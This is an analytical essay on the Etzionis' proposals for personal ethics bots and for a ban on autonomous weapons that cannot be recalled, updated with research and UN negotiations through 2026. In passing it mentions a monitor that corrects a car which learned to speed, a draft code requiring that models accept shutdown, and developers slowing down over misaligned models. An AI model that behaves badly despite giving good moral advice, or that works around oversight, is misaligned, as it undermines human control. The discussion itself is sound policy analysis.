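6. She can also commit herself in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens. For example, the bot could stop her from taking over the car in a fit of road rage, or mute the horn if she keeps blowing it.

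The Etzionis expected the bot to represent a person's values better than the person could. People choosing a charity look at a few features, such as its purpose and reputation, and ignore the rest, while a program can take them all into account. They also trusted conduct more than words. For example, a man may say he attends church regularly, but the bot would detect that he often plays golf during services.

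A driver who can overrule the bot at any moment can also overrule her own advance instruction that it restrain her. The bot therefore needs a rule about which instruction takes priority, and the rule must allow for emergencies, since a muted horn is dangerous when a truck is backing into the car.

The inference about her values is uncertain too. A Prius saves money on fuel, and she may buy local food for its taste. The donation to the Sierra Club is better evidence because it costs her money and she gets little in return. Thrift and concern for the environment would both lead her to use less air conditioning, but they conflict if cleaner fuel costs more. Even if she does care about the environment, the bot still has to estimate how much extra she would pay per gallon for it.

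The Etzionis describe the Nest thermostat, which more than a million people had used by 2017, as a simple ethics bot. It observes a household for a week to learn what temperatures its members like, then keeps to those temperatures when someone is home and saves energy when the house is empty. They count it as an ethics bot because it assesses people's preferences and applies them to the heating, which lets some households be more environmentally conscious than others.

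The Nest thermostat learns a family's comfort setting, but a week of temperature settings cannot show why they keep the house cool. They may care about the climate, want a lower bill or dislike heat. Nest's designers, rather than the family, decided that an empty house should save energy. When Nest moved the temperature by up to two degrees from what people preferred in order to help the environment, many rejected the change. Its findings would show that it had learned a moral value only if they also predicted something outside heating, such as which fuel the family buys.

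### Whether conduct reveals values

The man who plays golf during church services may be a hypocrite, or he may believe he should attend and keep failing to. The Etzionis' own examples assume that people can fall short of their values. In one, a man learns from his bot that he has given less to charity over ten years than he thought, and tells his financial program to give more. If his past giving had reflected his values, he would have had nothing to correct. He was able to override the program because he looked at the record, but people would use a bot largely to avoid looking at every decision.

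The Etzionis' objection to bottom-up learning seems to apply here too. If a car learns only what is common by watching many drivers, it would learn only what is usual for one driver by watching her. They reply that the bot only reads specific preferences and passes them on, without trying to teach the machine ethics. It also operates only where the law leaves the choice open, so it would not tell a car to speed through a school zone because its owner would do so.

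That reply keeps the bot within the law, but legal choices, such as where to shop, can still harm others. The Etzionis themselves describe a selfish owner's bot that shops for the best quality at the lowest price. It ignores whether the sellers have faced charges of polluting, underpaying workers or employing them in unsafe places overseas.

It is also odd for a communitarian to leave so much to individual preference. The Etzionis call the bot a "marriage between libertarianism" and AI, because each person defines the good for himself. They defend this by saying they found no workable way to turn a community's unlegislated values into instructions for personal machines. They add that a bot could show its owner how she compares with others in her community. But Etzioni himself says that communities uphold such values through praise and shame. Neighbours can reproach a driver for passing a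 stranded motorist, but she has an excuse if the bot made the decision while she was reading.

In the 2018 version, the bot also corrects a car that learns to speed. It resets the car's speed controls, alerts the owner and, if necessary, patches the program. The Etzionis call the AI Guardian that does this work a monitor. Having one program both learn the owner's preferences and correct the car creates a problem when the owner habitually speeds, because the bot would learn a preference that it must also suppress. The program would have to put the law first, and ethics bots would no longer deal only with choices the law leaves open.

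The Etzionis expect people to worry about privacy. They reply that nobody would have to use a bot, and that companies already keep detailed files on most Americans, with one company holding up to 1,500 items per person. If marketers can use this information to sell things, a person loses little by using it to guide her own machines. Some owners might also want a law that treats reading someone's bot without permission like reading a medical record. However, the bot would combine scattered facts into a moral profile, which may be more sensitive than any single fact. In *Keeping AI Legal*, the Etzionis wanted to outlaw this kind of inference, though here the owner consents to it.

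### How well current models infer a person's values

In 2017 Etzioni and Etzioni called ethics bots a research agenda and noted that even programs that recommend films were still works in progress. Researchers have since tested language models, the programs behind chatbots, on parts of an ethics bot's task.

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat with a friendly bot for about a month. A model then used the chats to predict how each person would answer a standard questionnaire covering 19 values. On a six-point scale, its predictions matched people's answers exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Random guessing would match about 17% of the time and come within one point at most half the time. In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 preferred the values chart based on their own answers over the model's chart.

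The cases where the model and a participant disagreed are as informative as the averages. One man said that his country's security mattered to him, but the model rated it low because he had never mentioned it. After reading the model's explanation, he began to doubt his own answer. A woman rated caring for nature highly, but the model gave her a low score, and she admitted she was "not doing much to contribute". An ethics bot that inferred values from conduct would probably score her low too, and whether that would be a mistake is debatable. Yun and colleagues also found that 17 of the 20 participants were worried about companies using this technology.

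A much larger test gave worse results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built models of individuals, or "digital twins", from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then compared the twins with the people themselves in 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, fairness and politics. The correlation between a twin's answers and its human's averaged only 0.20. Models that knew only 14 demographic facts about each person were worse at capturing differences between people, with a correlation of 0.145, but they were almost as accurate, scoring 0.746 to the twins' 0.748 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Peng and colleagues suspect that the twins often relied on stereotypes. A bot with the same weakness might assume that a Prius driver holds the values of a typical Prius driver.

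Neither test used the record of purchases and actions that the Etzionis had in mind, and newer models may do better. They will still have difficulty with people whose answers change when they are asked again, which is partly why the Etzionis had rejected polls. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a study in which people decided, over ten sessions, which patient should receive a kidney. Models trained on different sessions made significantly different predictions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines the same problem with 1,410 participants. A bot that updates itself has to distinguish a real change in a person's moral views from a temporary inconsistency.

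The bot may also influence the values it measures. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with a language model temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal interests and away from social ones, although the researchers had instructed the model not to advocate any values. If a bot discussed its owner's choices with her and then updated her profile, it could record a shift it had caused as her own values.

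Giving a machine a person's moral profile is now much easier than inferring that profile. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), researchers gave a model a list of 60 moral values, each scored from 0 to 1 for importance, and told it to judge dilemmas by that list alone. The bot could instruct a car in a similar way.

### Artificial moral agents and written values

Some philosophers think machines need to make moral judgments themselves. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan defend building "artificial moral agents", which make ethical judgments and act on them in new situations without human input at the time. Such a machine must represent moral principles explicitly, but it does not need consciousness or free will. By this definition, a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the fewer, because it has a rule to maximise happiness, is a crude moral agent, while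 a kettle that switches itself off is merely safe. Formosa and Ryan think engineers could probably build a simple version already, though they leave open whether anyone should.

Formosa and Ryan argue that safety alone is not enough in some situations. A safe robot will not push anyone into a river, but it will not rescue a drowning person either. A robot nurse may have too little medicine for all its patients, and a care robot may have to decide what to do when a patient refuses a pill. An ethics bot could help the care robot, since it might know how much the patient values independence. It would be less useful to the robot nurse, whose patients have different values and competing needs. Formosa and Ryan accept that people could lose moral skills by handing over too many decisions, and they want machines to make moral decisions only in certain settings.

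The Etzionis disagree with Formosa and Ryan less than they appear to. The Etzionis say machines cannot be moral agents because they lack self-awareness and passions, but Formosa and Ryan do not require these for moral agency. An ethics bot that applies its owner's concern for the environment to a situation nobody anticipated has to weigh that concern against the owner's time and money. This makes it close to what Formosa and Ryan call a moral agent, even if its values come from its owner.

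AI companies now write down values for their models. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a written constitution. The version published in January 2026 relies more on explaining values and cultivating judgment than on strict rules, though it includes some absolute prohibitions. Microsoft's draft code of conduct puts more weight on obedience. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so the draft is not evidence that the approach works.

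Etzioni and Etzioni concluded that "one need not, and most likely cannot, implant ethics into machines". The "cannot" now looks wrong if implanting ethics means giving a machine moral concepts it can apply to new cases. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people rated models' moral advice as comparable to or better than that of professional ethicists, and evidence that researchers can detect moral categories in a model's internal activity. The models acquired much of their grasp of morality from human writing, which is the bottom-up approach, and a constitution then adds principles from the top down. The Etzionis had considered the two approaches separately.

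However, a model that gives good moral advice may still behave badly, and OpenAI's slowdown over misaligned models shows that developers cannot yet rely on models to behave well. A constitution also does not show that a model has the self-awareness or passions that the Etzionis required of a moral agent.

The claim that machines need not have ethics of their own is also harder to defend for a chatbot than for a car. The law offers little guidance on how to advise someone whose career conflicts with a relationship, and a bot has no profile of a new user. The chatbot must still answer, and *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models have identifiable value preferences. The Etzionis expected a machine's values to come from the law or its owner, but a chatbot's values come from its training data and the company that develops it. Training mostly on English text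 can skew a model towards Western values, and a company can write a constitution for its model without the public argument that Etzioni thought a community needs to settle its values.

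## Autonomous weapons and the ban on those that cannot be recalled

The Etzionis opposed regulating AI as a whole, but they wanted to ban autonomous weapons that cannot be recalled. *Pros and Cons of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, published in the US Army journal *Military Review* in 2017, mostly reports what soldiers, lawyers and engineers had argued about weapons that choose their own targets. The Etzionis comment briefly along the way and make their own proposal at the end.

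### The case for autonomous weapons

Supporters expect these weapons to save soldiers' lives and fight in places soldiers cannot reach. The Pentagon considered robots better suited than humans to dull, dangerous or dirty missions, such as long flights, bomb disposal and work in radioactive areas. Jeffrey Thurnher of the US Naval War College added that lethal robots could act faster than any human and strike even after losing communications. Michael Byrnes, an Air Force captain, predicted that a single pilotless aircraft with a few hundred rounds and enough fuel could destroy a whole fleet of piloted ones.

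Supporters also expect savings. Each American soldier in Afghanistan cost the Pentagon about $850,000 a year, while the TALON, a small armed robot, cost $230,000 to build. These figures are not comparable, because the soldier's cost recurs every year and the robot's is a purchase price that leaves out repairs, transport and staff. The TALON also does not replace a soldier one for one, since a soldier has to operate it by remote control. A more useful comparison is General Robert Cone's 2014 forecast that support robots could let the Army cut a brigade from 4,000 soldiers to 3,000 without making it less effective.

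The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots could one day behave better than soldiers. A robot needs no instinct for self-preservation, so it does not have to shoot before it knows whether someone is a threat. Fear and hysteria would not cloud its judgment, and it could take in more information without distorting it to fit prior expectations. In a team of robots and humans, it would also be more likely to report a war crime, whereas human soldiers might cover for one another.

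Arkin's argument is about what future machines could do. Even a calm robot will kill a farmer if it mistakes him for a fighter. A lack of emotion has dangers too. Human Rights Watch warned in 2012 that a dictator could use robots against his own people without worrying that the robots would sympathise with their victims and turn on him.

### The case against them

The law of armed conflict requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey wanted to ban machines from choosing targets because they would have great difficulty making this distinction, as even humans do. The ethicist Robert Sparrow argued that somebody must be answerable for civilian deaths. When a soldier shoots, responsibility runs from the person who pulled the trigger to the commander who gave the order. When a machine picks the target, it may be impossible to tell whether a mistake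 came from a flaw in the program or from the machine's own decision-making. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use weapons that make it impossible to identify who is responsible.

In 2015, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter warning of an arms race and calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The Etzionis object that it is often unclear whether a weapon is offensive. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country with one could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation.

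Michael Schmitt, also of the Naval War College, replied to the critics by distinguishing illegal weapons from illegal uses of legal ones. Biological weapons are always illegal, whereas a rifle is legal but may not be used to shoot civilians. A weapon that cannot recognise civilians could therefore be lawful against tanks in a desert or warships at sea. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Sharkey's point justifies a total ban, but it leaves a case for limits, as the Etzionis say, and does not address Sparrow's problem.

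The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman preferred norms that would develop along with the technology. They expected people to become more comfortable with autonomous weapons once they were used to driverless cars and robotic surgery. They wanted the United States to work out principles, defend them in public, and resist demands for a grand treaty. The Etzionis suggest that one might call this a communitarian solution, presumably because it relies on shared expectations more than on law. But shared expectations work best among people who care about each other's opinions, and countries at war have less reason to care.

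### Levels of human control

Etzioni and Etzioni distinguish three levels of human control:

- **Human in the loop:** The weapon fires only on a human command. Israel's Iron Dome detects an incoming rocket and predicts its path, but a soldier decides whether to launch an interceptor.
- **Human on the loop:** The weapon selects targets and fires by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. US Navy ships have carried one such weapon, the Phalanx gun, since the 1980s. It can detect and shoot at missiles and fast aircraft without any human command. The Etzionis also put the SGR-A1 here, a sentry gun that Samsung built for South Korea's border with the North. It warns intruders, and if they do not surrender, either a soldier fires it remotely or, in automatic mode, it fires by itself.
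- **Human out of the loop:** The weapon selects targets and fires without any human input or interaction.

The main difference between Iron Dome and Phalanx is what happens if the operator does nothing. Iron Dome holds its fire, and Phalanx shoots.

### The proposed ban

The Etzionis assume that no country will give up autonomous weapons unless its adversaries do. They therefore look for a limit that rivals could accept and check. They do not think countries would ban all autonomy in weapons, because armies would have to scrap many weapons they already use. They also doubt that a ban on research and testing could work. People can develop these weapons in small workshops without leaving a trail, and satellites would not detect the work. Yet that same year, in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, they supported a pause in development.

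They propose instead an international ban on fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that nobody can recall or order to abandon a mission after launch. Such a weapon might malfunction and attack a city, and nobody could stop it. It could also go on killing after the two sides had made peace, as unmarked landmines do. If countries agreed on the ban and found a way to verify it, they could then try to limit weapons that are highly but not fully autonomous.

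The Etzionis are encouraged by the treaties on landmines, chemical weapons and biological weapons, which they say countries have honoured quite well, but the United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty. A ban on weapons that cannot be recalled would also be harder to verify. An inspector can recognise a landmine, but no satellite can see the software that determines whether a drone obeys an order to abort. The Etzionis' objection to a research ban therefore also applies to their own proposal.

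The proposed ban is also less strict than the rule in another chapter of Etzioni's 2018 book. That chapter, a revised article on driverless cars, would require a human in the loop, which would rule out Phalanx in its automatic mode. The ban would allow it because an operator can override it. The Etzionis could defend the ban as a first step, but they describe the next step only as "limiting" highly autonomous weapons.

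### The deterrent value of a weapon nobody can stop

The Etzionis concede that a weapon that cannot be recalled makes a threat more believable, which may give even a sensible government a reason to want one.

Suppose a country warns its rival that it will retaliate if the rival's troops cross a border. The rival may bet that the country's leaders will back down, because retaliation could start a war they would rather avoid. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling described how a country can make such a threat credible by giving up its freedom to back down. A weapon that attacks automatically when troops cross the border, and that nobody can call off, would remove that freedom.

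The Etzionis think countries might give up this advantage in return for a more secure peace. A bomber still "running loose" after a ceasefire could restart the fighting, so the country that launched it has reason to fear it too. But a government that trusts its deterrent does not expect a war, and may give little weight to how one would end. A country facing a much stronger neighbour might be especially reluctant to give up such a threat.

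### Applying the ban to a missile, a drone and a sentry gun

The Etzionis' ban does not cover a fire-and-forget missile, even though it steers itself after launch and cannot be recalled. A soldier chooses the target, such as a tank, so the missile is not fully autonomous. A ban on every weapon that cannot be recalled would also cover bullets and artillery shells, which no army would accept.

It is harder to classify a missile that flies to an area and attacks the first ship that matches a stored radar image. A human launches the missile, but the missile selects the ship. It flies for only a short time, so it is unlikely to go on killing after a peace agreement. A ban would have to limit how long a weapon can operate, as well as require a means of recall, to address the Etzionis' fear of weapons that outlast a war.

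Operators may be able to recall a drone when it takes off but not when it reaches its target. On 1 June 2025, 117 Ukrainian drones attacked airbases deep inside Russia. According to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, humans chose the targets, but a drone that had locked on could keep tracking its target and strike it even if jamming cut the radio link. Because humans chose the targets, these drones fall outside the ban. A drone that chose its own targets would pass the Etzionis' test if its operator only had to be able to abort the mission in normal conditions, but not if the operator had to be able to abort it under jamming, which is common in war. The drone's makers could program it to return or destroy itself when it lost contact, but the enemy could then defeat it just by jamming it, which gives the makers a strong military reason to let it carry on.

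A setting determines whether the SGR-A1 gun has a human in the loop, who fires it remotely, or a human on the loop, who supervises while it fires automatically. If the soldier walks away or loses the connection, nobody can stop it. An inspector who examined the gun one day could not tell which mode it would be in the next. Because banning a type of weapon would not solve this, countries would have to restrict how armies use the gun, which is harder to verify.

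### Human judgment and responsibility

An operator who can abort an attack does not necessarily exercise much judgment over it. Phalanx has to react to a missile within seconds, so its operator has very little time to correct a mistake. Someone supervising dozens of drones may not notice that one of them has selected a school bus. To make a real decision, an operator needs to know what the weapon is about to attack and have time to intervene, but the Etzionis' criterion requires neither.

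The ban also does not settle who is responsible for a wrongful death. Investigators could blame the operator for not stopping the attack, but that would be unfair if she had only two seconds and a blurred image. It would also help the people who bought the weapon and ordered its use avoid blame. The Etzionis hold makers responsible for machines that lack sufficient controls, and extending this to the commanders who deploy such weapons would partly answer Sparrow. In the weapons article, however, they write that it is unclear "who or what is to blame", and they do not return to the question when they propose the ban.

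### The UN draft and the Red Cross position

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for 12 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the treaty's group of government experts, contains draft rules for weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. It would prohibit using such weapons if they are inherently indiscriminate, if users cannot anticipate and limit their effects, or if they cannot comply with the law of armed conflict.

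These prohibitions largely repeat existing law. In a 2015 article that the Etzionis cite, the legal scholars Gregory Noone and Diana Noone pointed out that nobody defends weapons that ignore the law of armed conflict.

Under the draft, countries "should" make sure that operators can deactivate a weapon in good time, "and/or" that the weapon has a mechanism that destroys or disables it. This recommendation is weaker than the ban the Etzionis wanted, but in one respect it suits their purpose better. A drone that accepted no orders after launch but destroyed itself within an hour would meet the recommendation and fail the Etzionis' test, even though it could not go on killing long after a ceasefire. The draft also recommends limits on how long a weapon operates, over what area and how many attacks it makes.

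Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) criticised the draft for not making clear that a lack of human control is grounds for a prohibition. In September, before the experts adopted their final report, Human Rights Watch urged them to keep the passage on deactivating weapons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross is more concerned with what users know before they activate a weapon. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) objects that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. Being able to call off an attack does not give the user that knowledge. In August 2026 the ICRC recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. It would restrict the rest to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships, which excludes objects such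 as bridges that become targets only because of how an army uses them.

The Red Cross would ban the SGR-A1 in automatic mode because it shoots at people, while the Etzionis would allow it as long as a soldier could override it. The Etzionis would ban a tank-hunting drone that nobody could recall, but neither of these two Red Cross proposals would forbid it outright. The Red Cross and the Etzionis would both allow Phalanx to shoot down missiles.

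### The talks, US policy and battlefield use in 2026

The expert group's final report in September disappointed supporters of new rules. Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, reported that the text defined autonomous weapons but weakened the provisions on controlling them. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, nevertheless judged the text a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, which it hoped the convention's review conference would start in November.

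The conference did not do so. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, it still called on countries to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but news reports give the same outcome. Countries will work on an instrument until 2028 without having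 decided whether it will be binding.

Reuters reported in March 2026 that the United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* similarly defends American policy, arguing that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already contains the kind of rules that the UN General Assembly has called for. The Etzionis had cited the 2012 version, which requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". However, the Pentagon decides what is appropriate and can rewrite the directive.

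Recent events give some reason to doubt how much restraint the Pentagon will show. In February 2026 it rejected the AI company Anthropic's condition that its products not be used for fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls this a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That goes a little far, since rejecting a supplier's conditions does not show which weapons the Pentagon will build. But the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had already promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", in a speech quoted in Volpi Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

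Horowitz (2016) wrote in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that lethal autonomous weapons "do not generally exist today". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that by November 2026, activists said armies had used drones able to strike targets independently, but only in a few cases. Many of the weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East that worry diplomats are semi-autonomous, and the Etzionis' ban would not cover those for which a human chooses the target.

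Some observers and former military officials now suggest negotiating outside the convention, where a single country could not block a treaty. Supporters of the landmine ban did this in the 1990s and got a treaty, but the United States and Russia did not join. If those two countries also stayed out of a treaty on weapons that cannot be recalled, their adversaries would, on the Etzionis' own assumption, refuse to give up such weapons.
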